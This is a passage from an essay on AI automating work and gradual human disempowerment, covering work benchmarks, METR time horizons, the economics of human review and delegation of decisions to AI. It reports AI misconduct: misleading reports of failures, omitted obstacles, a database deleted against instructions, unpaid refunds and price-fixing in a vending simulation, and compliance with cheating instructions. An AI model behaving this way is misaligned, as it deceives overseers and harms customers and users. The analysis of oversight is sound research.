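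Restrepo's model includes this effect, which is why wages don't fall to zero. But the effect doesn't reserve any essential work for people. Suppose AI designs all the chips and people do all the bookkeeping. When the AI economy has quadrupled, it needs four times as much bookkeeping from the same number of people. Eventually computers have to do some of it. From then on, an hour of human bookkeeping is worth only the computing it saves.

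Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that people can do something useful, but not that they can live on what it pays. The wage might be generous if computing is expensive or AI does the job inefficiently, but it might also be less than the cost of food. The basic argument also leaves out the trouble of hiring and supervising somebody, which is why Duvenaud expects some people to be unemployable at any wage.

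Even a well-paid job may give its holder little influence. In the long run Restrepo describes, everybody could work in hotels, theaters and design studios while AI ran the power stations and the police. A strike by hotel staff would disrupt vacations, but the economy would carry on. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in the AGI world "we would not be missed".

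Restrepo's list of possible supplementary work also includes the work of judges, whose power comes from the law and from officials who carry out their rulings, not from the economy's need for their labor. People could therefore keep some influence through their legal rights after their work stopped mattering much to the economy. They could also own the computers. Restrepo suggests paying everyone an income from AI's gains or treating computing as a public resource like land. A public resource could protect people's influence better than a monthly payment would, but only if they also had a say in how AI used it.

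### What tests of real work show

Several tests compare AI's output with that of professionals to measure how much of some kinds of work AI can do now, which the economic models don't measure. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects, such as product animations, architectural plans and data analysis, mostly collected from freelancers who had already done them for clients. Half of the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. The AI receives the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

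The best AI agent managed this on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Stronger models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have been released since then.

Some of the increase came from giving agents more time and better tools. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had only an hour per project and little of the relevant software. In the Fable 5 test, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI to criticize their drafts. But Claude Opus 4.5 had scored only 4% with a much longer time limit and more software, so better models probably account for much of the rise.

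A model with a higher success rate may still not save clients money. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. The projects cost an average of $633 when people did them, so AI attempts costing the full $150 would have to succeed 24% of the time to break even, even if checking were free. Fable 5 fell short of that. If a model succeeded 40% of the time on the same budget, a client could save money on a $633 project as long as checking the work cost less than about $103. On a $200 project, the client would lose money. However, cheap projects may need much less than $150 of computing, and newer models may cost less to run.

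The index has its own measure of savings, called "autoflation", which adds up the cost of the cheapest successful way to do each project. It leaves out what the client spends on failed attempts and on identifying them. Failures can be hard to spot. GPT-5.5, for example, used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. An automated judge that the testers tried accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. Checking this kind of work may therefore cost more than the translation agency's $13, and AI can't yet do the checking.

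The Center for AI Safety also found that AI did no worse on projects that took people longer. Current models finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they still can't do some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music. A long time horizon in software is therefore weak evidence that a model can do many other kinds of work.

AI scores much higher on GDPval, a test by OpenAI. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, most of them research and writing that would take a professional about a day. Experts devised the tasks, and other experts compare AI's output with a professional's. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had the best official result, 74%, winning 60% of comparisons and tying 14%. The best score on the Remote Labor Index at the time was about 4%, so how close AI seemed to replacing professionals depended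 heavily on which tasks the testers chose. Much stronger models have come out since, so the GDPval figure is probably higher now.

Kan and colleagues criticize GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy rather than by where the best AI is most valuable. Their own test covers areas such as chip design and finance but leaves out government. Their choice may be right for tracking the most advanced models, but GDPval's is more useful for studying gradual disempowerment, where it matters whether AI can do the ordinary work of a government office.

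Fortune (2026) reports an MIT study in which AI models did minimally sufficient work on roughly 65% of tasks in late 2025, but never had more than a 50% chance of producing superior work. An employer who needs only adequate work could therefore switch to AI much sooner than one who needs excellent work.

The research group Epoch AI set a stricter standard by testing AI on its own employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and research design. Each of six models got its own workspace, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help.

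*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average in the October 2026 results. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, which a careless reader might have believed. In November, Epoch tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and none met its standard for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

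Epoch's results are good evidence that the best models can't yet replace its staff, but weaker evidence about whether they save money. A draft that meets 65% of the requirements can be worth having if fixing it is quicker than starting again. The score also leaves out some work that AI has already learned to do. The researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

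### Work that the tests leave out

All three tests cover work on a computer. The Remote Labor Index includes 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance site Upwork, so a score of 15.8% doesn't mean AI can do 15.8% of remote work, let alone of all work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical labor, projects that require dealing with people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out some software development because evaluators couldn't easily judge it in a web browser.

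In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do with a computer. He points out that this excludes most jobs, in which computer work is only one task among many. A school principal writes reports and budgets, but she also calms angry parents, notices that a teacher is struggling and decides whom to promote.

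On GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the AI also gets a clear assignment with all the necessary information, and the requirements don't change partway through. Brand and Burnham expect that even if AI scored very high, professionals would delegate more and spend more time planning and checking, but would not be replaced entirely. The tests include little of the work that gives people the most influence over others, such as deciding what an organization should do, negotiating with a rival or persuading a committee. AI could become much cheaper than people at producing reports while the people who decide what to do with them remained hard to replace.

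## How reliable AI must be before people are taken out of the work

The translation agency would save another $13 per contract if it stopped checking the AI's work. Whether it should depends on how often the AI is wrong, how many of its errors the checker catches and how much each missed error costs.

Suppose an insurer pays c for a person to check one decision made by an AI. The person catches a share d of the errors, and every error that gets through costs the insurer L. If the AI is wrong at a rate e, each check saves d × e × L on average, so checking loses money when e is below c/(dL). With a $5 check that catches 80% of errors, and errors that cost $1,000, the threshold is 0.625%, or one wrong decision in 160.

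The threshold varies widely with the cost of an error. If an error costs only $20, as it might in a product description for an online shop, checking is worthwhile only when the AI is wrong more than 31% of the time. Employers already treat people in much the same way. The claims handler in the burst-pipe example makes a $500 mistake once in a hundred claims, so a $5 check of each claim would save only $4 on average. AI can therefore work unsupervised without being more reliable than the person it replaced.

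### Bored reviewers and other people's losses

If reviewers get bored and catch only 40% of errors, the insurer's threshold doubles to 1.25%. The insurer would then remove reviewers sooner. It would stop reviewing an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, even though alert reviewers would still be worth paying for.

Reviewers may also get worse at catching the AI's errors as it makes fewer of them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), asked people to look for tools in pictures of luggage. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the bags contained one, but 30% when one bag in a hundred did.

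An insurer may not notice if the people reviewing its AI's decisions stop paying attention, because it sees only the errors they catch. At $5 per check and $1,000 per error, review pays for itself as long as reviewers catch at least one error in every 200 decisions. If they catch fewer, the AI may have become very good or the reviewers may have stopped paying attention. The insurer can find out by planting known errors among the decisions, which also gives reviewers something to find. Airports do much the same when they add images of weapons to luggage scans.

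The insurer counts only the losses it has to pay. If a wrongly refused claim costs the customer $1,000, but only one customer in five complains and gets the money, the average error costs the insurer $200. Its threshold rises to about 3.1%, five times what it would be if the insurer bore the whole loss. Liability law can lower the threshold. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares.

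Some laws keep a person in the work however low the AI's error rate is. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects, though it allows exceptions. A bank might therefore keep a loan officer long after her corrections save it less than her salary. Regulators expect her involvement to be more than token, but if she agrees with the software 99% of the time, an outsider would struggle to prove whether she is thinking about the cases.

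### What time horizons measure

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how much work AI can do without help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how they are calculated. Models attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the same tasks. METR then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths, in human time, at which the model's chance of success on that curve is 50% and 80%.

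In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been doubling about every 3.6 months. METR bases these hours on how long a task takes somebody who has the skills but is new to the project, so the figure doesn't mean that models can replace an experienced employee for 27 hours. The models themselves usually finish a task several times faster than a person would.

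An AI that fails half the time is far too unreliable to work without review in the insurer's example. METR doesn't publish a time horizon at 99% success because doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Estimates at that level therefore rely on assumptions about how success rates fall as tasks get longer.

### Ord's half-life

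*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes the simplest assumption, that an AI has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a human would take. Forethought's web version of the paper compares this to radioactive decay. One possible reason is that a task consists of many steps, and failing any of them can end the attempt.

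If an AI's 50% time horizon is H, its chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/H). An AI with a 27-hour horizon would complete tasks of about 9 hours 80% of the time and tasks of about 23 minutes 99% of the time. The insurer's threshold of a 0.625% failure rate would limit its unsupervised work to tasks of about 15 minutes.

METR's own figures at 80% are shorter than the model predicts. The GPT-5 figures below are those relayed by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

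| Model | METR's 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | about 1 hour 35 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 4 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |

If the newest models have similar gaps between the two levels, a 27-hour horizon at 50% would correspond to about 2 to 5 hours at 80%, not 9. But the figures for long tasks are very uncertain. METR later lowered its 50% estimate for Opus 4.6 to about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

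In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped his earlier assumption of a constant failure rate. It accepted a reanalysis of METR's data in which every model became less likely to fail as a task continued. An agent that has understood the assignment and found the right files, for example, may already be past the steps where it was most likely to fail. Agents are therefore more likely to complete long tasks than his first model implied, but also more likely to fail at short ones, which consist entirely of the riskier early steps.

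The revised model has a second number, k, for how quickly the risk falls. The risk stays constant when k is 1 and falls faster when k is lower. Most AI models have a k of about 0.6, which has hardly changed as they have improved, while people have a k of about 0.37. With a k of 0.6, a 27-hour horizon becomes about 4 hours at 80% success, which is within the range that METR's figures suggest, and less than a minute and a half at 99%.

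METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the revised model, and the horizons they give at 99% reliability can differ by a factor of 20. Ord slightly prefers the revised model because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

The difference between Ord's two models matters less if AI keeps improving at the current rate. Their estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of about 17, which is roughly four doublings, or 15 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months. METR expects horizons at high success rates to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%. The table gives some reason to doubt this, since the 50% horizon grew more than sixfold between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 while the 80% horizon grew only two-and-a-half-fold. But METR changed its tasks in between, so this comparison is rough.

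### How far to trust the time horizons

METR had few long tasks on which to test these models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite it introduced in January 2026 took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). The November tests added longer tasks, but most of their human completion times are estimates.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the original results after allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3 if METR's human times were systematically wrong.

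Human working time is also a poor guide to how hard short tasks are for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Ord's original 23-minute estimate falls within the 2-to-30-minute range, so it would be risky to conclude that an AI is safe to leave alone with 20-minute jobs but not 30-minute ones.

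AI agents do much worse on ordinary work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform on its employees' own assignments. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They completed 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. The 46% result suggests a 50% horizon of about two to three hours on research tasks, roughly a tenth of METR's highest figure.

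The gap may be larger at 80% success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared companies' internal results with estimates based on METR's chart and found the estimates 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), Naam put the real 80% horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

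Naam's comparison probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. He inferred the benchmark horizons from the models' scores on a different index, and some of the tasks employees set may have been impossible or so badly described that a person would have failed too. But an employer would face those tasks as well. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite test of success, which many real assignments lack.

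### Average ability and reliability

Two AI agents with the same success rate can need very different amounts of supervision. An insurer whose AI fails mainly on handwritten invoices can send those to a person, but if the AI fails at random, the insurer has to check everything.

Real agents combine both patterns. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

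Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured such differences directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general research tasks and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, introduced technical faults and asked the agents how confident they were in their results.

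Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability rose moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the more open-ended research tasks. Agents often failed at tasks they had completed on another attempt, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled technical faults such as tool timeouts well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded.

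The confidence ratings matter most for the review rule. On average, recent models' confidence matched their success rates more closely than older models' did. But an employer also needs to know which answers are likely to be wrong. On the research tasks, the models had not become noticeably better at identifying those answers, and some of the newest were worse.

Suppose an AI decides 1,000 insurance claims and gets 20 wrong. At that 2% error rate, the insurer should keep checking its decisions. If the AI could flag 100 doubtful claims that included 18 of the errors, the other 900 would contain only two, an error rate of about 0.2%. The insurer could then stop checking those 900, even though the AI was no more accurate. If the flags were no better than chance, the insurer would have to keep checking every claim.

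Rabanser and colleagues used only two sets of tasks, and the gap between accuracy and reliability could be smaller in other kinds of work. They also didn't test the models released in autumn 2026, so reliability may have improved more since. But some tests of the newer models suggest that the gap hasn't disappeared.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it found that GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Its earlier *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

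If two models each knew the answers to 70 of 100 questions, one with a guessing rate of 59% would give about 18 wrong answers and one with a rate of 4% would give about one. The second would admit to not knowing the other 29, which a person could then look up. The first might well be the better choice for someone who checks every answer anyway, but it would be much worse for someone who doesn't.

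GPT-6.2 Astra also had a problem that makes review less effective. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. If an agent prepares a company's sales report without the file for March and doesn't say so, a manager who reads only the finished report has little chance of catching the error. OpenAI says that extra instructions in its coding tool, Codex, substantially reduce these omissions. If agents mentioned such obstacles more often, a company could detect more errors without hiring anybody.

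### Waymo's safety drivers

Some industries set the acceptable failure rate in advance. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, as Rabanser and colleagues note. Waymo had no comparable official target when it opened a driverless taxi service to the public in suburban Phoenix in October 2020.

Waymo published its safety record that month, covering 6.1 million miles with trained drivers behind the wheel in 2019 and another 65,000 miles without them. Whenever a driver had taken over to avoid a possible collision, the company simulated what the car would have done alone. It counted 18 real collisions or other contacts and 29 simulated ones. The simulations gave an estimate of how many errors the safety drivers were catching, which the review rule requires.

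This record was far too short to show whether the cars would kill fewer people than human drivers. If a system completes n trials without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. American roads have roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so Waymo would have needed about 230 million miles without a death to show that its cars did better. Waymo passed that total only long after it had removed the drivers, and the favorable record that Skorburg describes came mostly from driving without them.

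Waymo largely decided for itself how reliable its cars had to be before it removed the drivers. Arizona asked companies to certify that their cars could obey traffic laws and stop safely if something failed. California was stricter and did not let Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours until August 2023. Waymo has also kept remote staff, who respond when a car's software requests help with an unclear situation.

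### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah announced a trial in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The trial covers about 190 common drugs and excludes riskier ones such as controlled substances. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. After that, the AI can renew prescriptions in that class without waiting for a doctor's approval. The state and the company set this threshold together, under a program that lets Utah relax its rules for AI experiments.

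Even if the doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. Whether that is low enough depends on how much an error costs. Suppose a doctor's review costs $10 and catches 80% of serious errors, and that a serious error, such as a missed drug interaction, costs $20,000. Review would then be worth keeping until the rate of serious errors fell below about 0.06%, and it would take nearly 5,000 reviews with no serious errors to show that the rate was that low.

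There are also reasons to end the reviews sooner. Patients sometimes run out of medicine while they wait for a renewal, which can also harm them. If waiting for a doctor cost the average patient another $40, a review would in effect cost $50, and the threshold would rise to about 0.3%. Doctors could also check a random sample of later renewals to detect a growing problem at a fraction of the cost. But the most dangerous errors might be too rare to appear in either the reviews or the sample.

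### Coding agents that work without approval

Users of coding agents decide when to stop approving each step. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally needs approval before it edits a file or runs a command, but users can let it act without approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

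Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. This may be better oversight, because someone who has already approved many requests probably isn't reading each new one.

Turning off approvals works less well for actions that nobody can undo. Suppose an approval takes 10 seconds of a programmer's time, worth about 17 cents, and catches half of the errors. If an error costs $10 to reverse, requiring approval stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 3% of actions are wrong. But if the agent can also delete a customer database worth $100,000, requiring approval for that command is worthwhile even if the risk of a mistaken deletion is one in 100,000. A user who turns off all approvals applies the same threshold to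 both kinds of action. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

Anthropic has since offered a compromise in which a separate AI model checks risky actions and blocks those that seem to go beyond what the user wanted. Its *Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users had been approving 93% of requests. In a test on a small set of real cases where an agent had overstepped, the checker missed 17%. An automated check costs so little that it can be worth keeping even when errors are too rare to justify paying a person to look.

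## Handing management, strategy and policy decisions to AI

A programmer who lets a coding agent run commands without approval still decides what program to build. Deciding what to build gives her more influence than approving each command would, because whoever sets goals and budgets directs everyone who does the work. Suppose a hospital replaces 200 clerks with AI but keeps its director. She can still open a clinic in a poor district, even if it will lose money. If the hospital instead keeps the clerks and replaces the director, people do nearly all the work but AI decides whether the clinic opens. The clerks might block a plan they hated by going on strike, but they would have no say in what the hospital planned next.

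### Four steps of delegation

Delegation means letting AI make a decision, or following its advice so regularly that the human decision is a formality. It can happen in steps. Suppose a town council has $50 million to spend.

| Step | What the AI does | What the council must do to get a different budget |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Writes a budget from the council's instructions | Change the instructions or edit the draft |
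| Advising | Recommends how to divide the money | Choose something else |
| Deciding by default | Sets a budget that takes effect unless the council objects within ten days | Notice a problem, agree on an alternative and object in time |
| Deciding alone | Sets the budget without review | Take back the power to set budgets |

Even when an AI only drafts options, it has some influence, because busy councilors tend to discuss the options in front of them. But the council usually loses the most control when the AI's choice takes effect by default, because only disagreeing then takes work. This can happen without a vote. If the council follows the AI's advice for ten years and lets go of the staff who could estimate what an alternative would cost, the AI is in effect making the decisions, even if the council still has the formal authority.

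The subject of a decision matters as much as how much of it is handed to AI. A council that lets AI route its garbage trucks without any review has given up less control than one that always takes its advice on which neighborhoods get schools. To check how much influence councilors still have, a council could ask them to write down their priorities before they see the budget AI proposes. If the final budget matches the AI's no matter what they wrote, the councilors have no real influence over it.

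### Forecasting

Good decisions depend on good predictions, and AI now predicts many events about as well as the best people. In September 2026, AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and machines, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Four weeks earlier, a bot called laertes was already 40 points ahead of the best human, de Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year before he had thought language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions.

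Metaculus also compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In summer 2026 the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A year earlier they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so a government that wanted AI forecasts would have to choose its bots carefully.

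The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, came to a similar conclusion on a different test. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim in *Not So Fast*, saying that language models haven't matched superforecasters in its work for clients. It admits that its sample is small, but points out that Metaculus questions are short-term, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. In Metaculus's spring 2026 comparison, for example, all 297 scored questions were about events due by the end of May, whereas a minister redesigning pensions needs to know what will happen in 30 years.

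Policy decisions also depend on conditional forecasts. A minister deciding whether to raise the retirement age wants to know what will happen either way. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, such as whether the Democrats will win an election. But he thinks it is still unclear how well AI does on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic win would affect the chances of a stock market crash.

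### Choosing experiments and problems

A good decision-maker also has to know what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight AI research problems, such as choosing the data for training a language model. A model or a human expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, and the same coding agent ran the experiments for both. Each had up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. If an expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model counted as twice as efficient.

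Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task (95% confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The models still had weaknesses. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid how they scored the work on four of the tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the experts could see their scores, so they might also have done worse with the scoring hidden. But managers and ministers rarely have a score, so if the drop is real, TasteVal's main result overstates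 how well the same models would do those jobs.

TasteVal also gives the researcher a problem to solve. Deciding which problems are worth solving is closer to strategy, and AI seems to be weaker at it. In Anthropic's test of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for other researchers. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with what people in the same fields went on to publish. The AI agents found the same broad directions but fell well short on the concrete approaches.

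Both tests measure agreement with people, so they would also give a low score to an AI whose judgment was better than the researchers'. Anthropic uses agreement because nobody has a reliable answer key for which research is worth doing.

### Running a shop

A shopkeeper, unlike a forecaster, has to deal with people who want something. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices and answered customers, while people filled the shelves. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025), one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount even though they were nearly all of its customers. It also bought metal cubes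 and sold them at a loss. The value of the business fell from $1,000 to less than $800.

*Project Vend: Phase two* (December 2025) reports that the AI shopkeeper had improved a lot. Anthropic had switched to newer models, given them software for tracking stock and customers, and made them check prices and delivery times before quoting. Few weeks now ended in a loss. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to these ordinary procedures. It also added an AI chief executive, which helped less because it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

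Claude remained easy to persuade. It was ready to agree to a contract for future deliveries of onions at a fixed price until someone pointed out that American law bans onion futures. When *The Wall Street Journal* tried a version of the shop in its newsroom, reporters talked the AI into giving away most of its stock. It also bought a PlayStation and a live fish, and ended up more than $1,000 in debt. An AI running a ministry would face lobbyists with far more to gain than free goods from a shop.

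Later models have been better at making money, though not always honestly. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 set a record in Andon Labs' simulated vending business by turning $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year. It had been told to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance, and it promised customers refunds that it never sent and fixed prices with competitors. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, so the model fell far short even on profit alone. Much stronger models have come out since.

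### Vague goals and dishonesty

People also behave differently when they can give a machine a goal and leave the details to it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, by Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025), reports 13 studies of this. In the basic task, participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they did the reporting themselves. When a machine did the reporting and participants chose how far it should aim for accuracy or for profit, only 12% to 16% chose complete honesty.

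These participants didn't have to tell the machine to lie, or think about any particular lie. When others had to give it explicit rules, such as what to report after rolling a three, far more stayed honest. A board could do something similar by telling an AI manager to raise profits without asking how.

Köbis and colleagues also compared how human agents and language models responded to written instructions. The models were far more likely than the humans to carry out instructions to cheat as much as possible. Warnings against cheating reduced this cheating but usually didn't eliminate it. The most effective warnings explicitly banned the specific kind of cheating.

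The stakes were small, and a director who could go to prison for fraud might be more careful than someone earning a few extra cents. But the machine needed almost no capability to affect participants' honesty, since a very simple program can misreport a die roll. An employee who refuses to falsify the accounts limits what her managers can do, and a company can lose that check long before AI is good enough to manage anything.

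### Why slow feedback makes judgment hard to test

Suppose a company's directors make the right call on half of the acquisitions they consider, and an AI would be right 60% of the time. That improvement would be valuable, but detecting it reliably would take about 200 decisions. Metaculus collected more than 200 questions in a few months, whereas a company that considers four acquisitions a year would need 50 years to make that many decisions.

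The calculation also assumes that everybody can tell which decisions were right. If a company buys a rival and profits fall, they might have fallen further without the purchase, and nobody can rerun the year to find out. People may also disagree about what counts as success. A higher minimum wage might raise most workers' pay but put others out of work, and two economists who agree on the size of both effects can still disagree about whether the policy was good.

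This makes it hard to say how capable AI must be before organizations hand it their most important decisions. An insurer can find out within months that its claims software makes too many mistakes. But a company might keep its directors for decades after AI could have done better, because it has no proof that AI would. Or it might replace them much too early, because the AI is cheap and writes convincing plans, and find out only when the plans fail. Whether organizations delegate strategy may therefore depend more on how good AI's judgment seems than on how good it is.

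Decisions about war are an extreme case. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations in which five language models, including GPT-4, played national leaders. All five tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. These models are now very old, and newer ones may be much more careful, but real nuclear crises are too rare for any government to test the models on many of them.

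### What companies and governments have actually delegated

The evidence from companies mostly concerns tasks, not strategy. In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) studied more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing for a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The main change was that workers moved from doing a task to supervising it. Some customer service staff, for example, now monitor a bot's conversations with customers instead of talking to the customers themselves. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reported the study in October alongside the argument of Kulveit and colleagues.

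One common use does come close to judgment. When a project needs advice from several kinds of expert, some companies use AI to predict what the experts would have said, based on their past work. This avoids a meeting, but the company's lawyer may never hear about a plan she would have opposed for a reason that doesn't appear in her past work. Armstrong and Shah found that companies varied greatly in how they used AI and that employees often had a lot of say in it, which suggests that managers were still making the important choices. But the researchers did their interviews between 2023 and 2025, according to MIT Sloan, so we can learn little from the study about the much more capable agents of late 2026.

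In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would make public contracts free of corruption. Diella had started as a virtual assistant on the government's website. The decree that appointed Rama's cabinet made him responsible for setting up and running Diella, and Reuters reported at the time that the government had given no details of any human oversight. Diella's title is therefore very little evidence of who awards the contracts. Even if Diella did choose the winners, the officials who wrote its criteria and controlled its data could favor a friend's company.

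In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to use AI to help write its laws and suggest amendments, which it said could make lawmaking up to 70% faster. The city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, had already passed a law written by ChatGPT, about stolen water meters, in 2023. Only after the unanimous vote did the councilor who proposed the law reveal that ChatGPT had written it, so his colleagues could have rejected it but couldn't take its origin into account.

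ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's top lawyer told staff that rules didn't need to be perfect or even very good, only "good enough". Officials still have to approve these rules, the public can comment on them and courts can strike them down. But the department also wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and the less time officials have to think about a rule, the more its content depends on Gemini's draft.

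AI can also influence a government without any title or program, and a public register of AI ministers would not show that influence. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. He was free to ignore their answers, and nobody outside his office can tell how often he did.

### Should people ever hand over such decisions?

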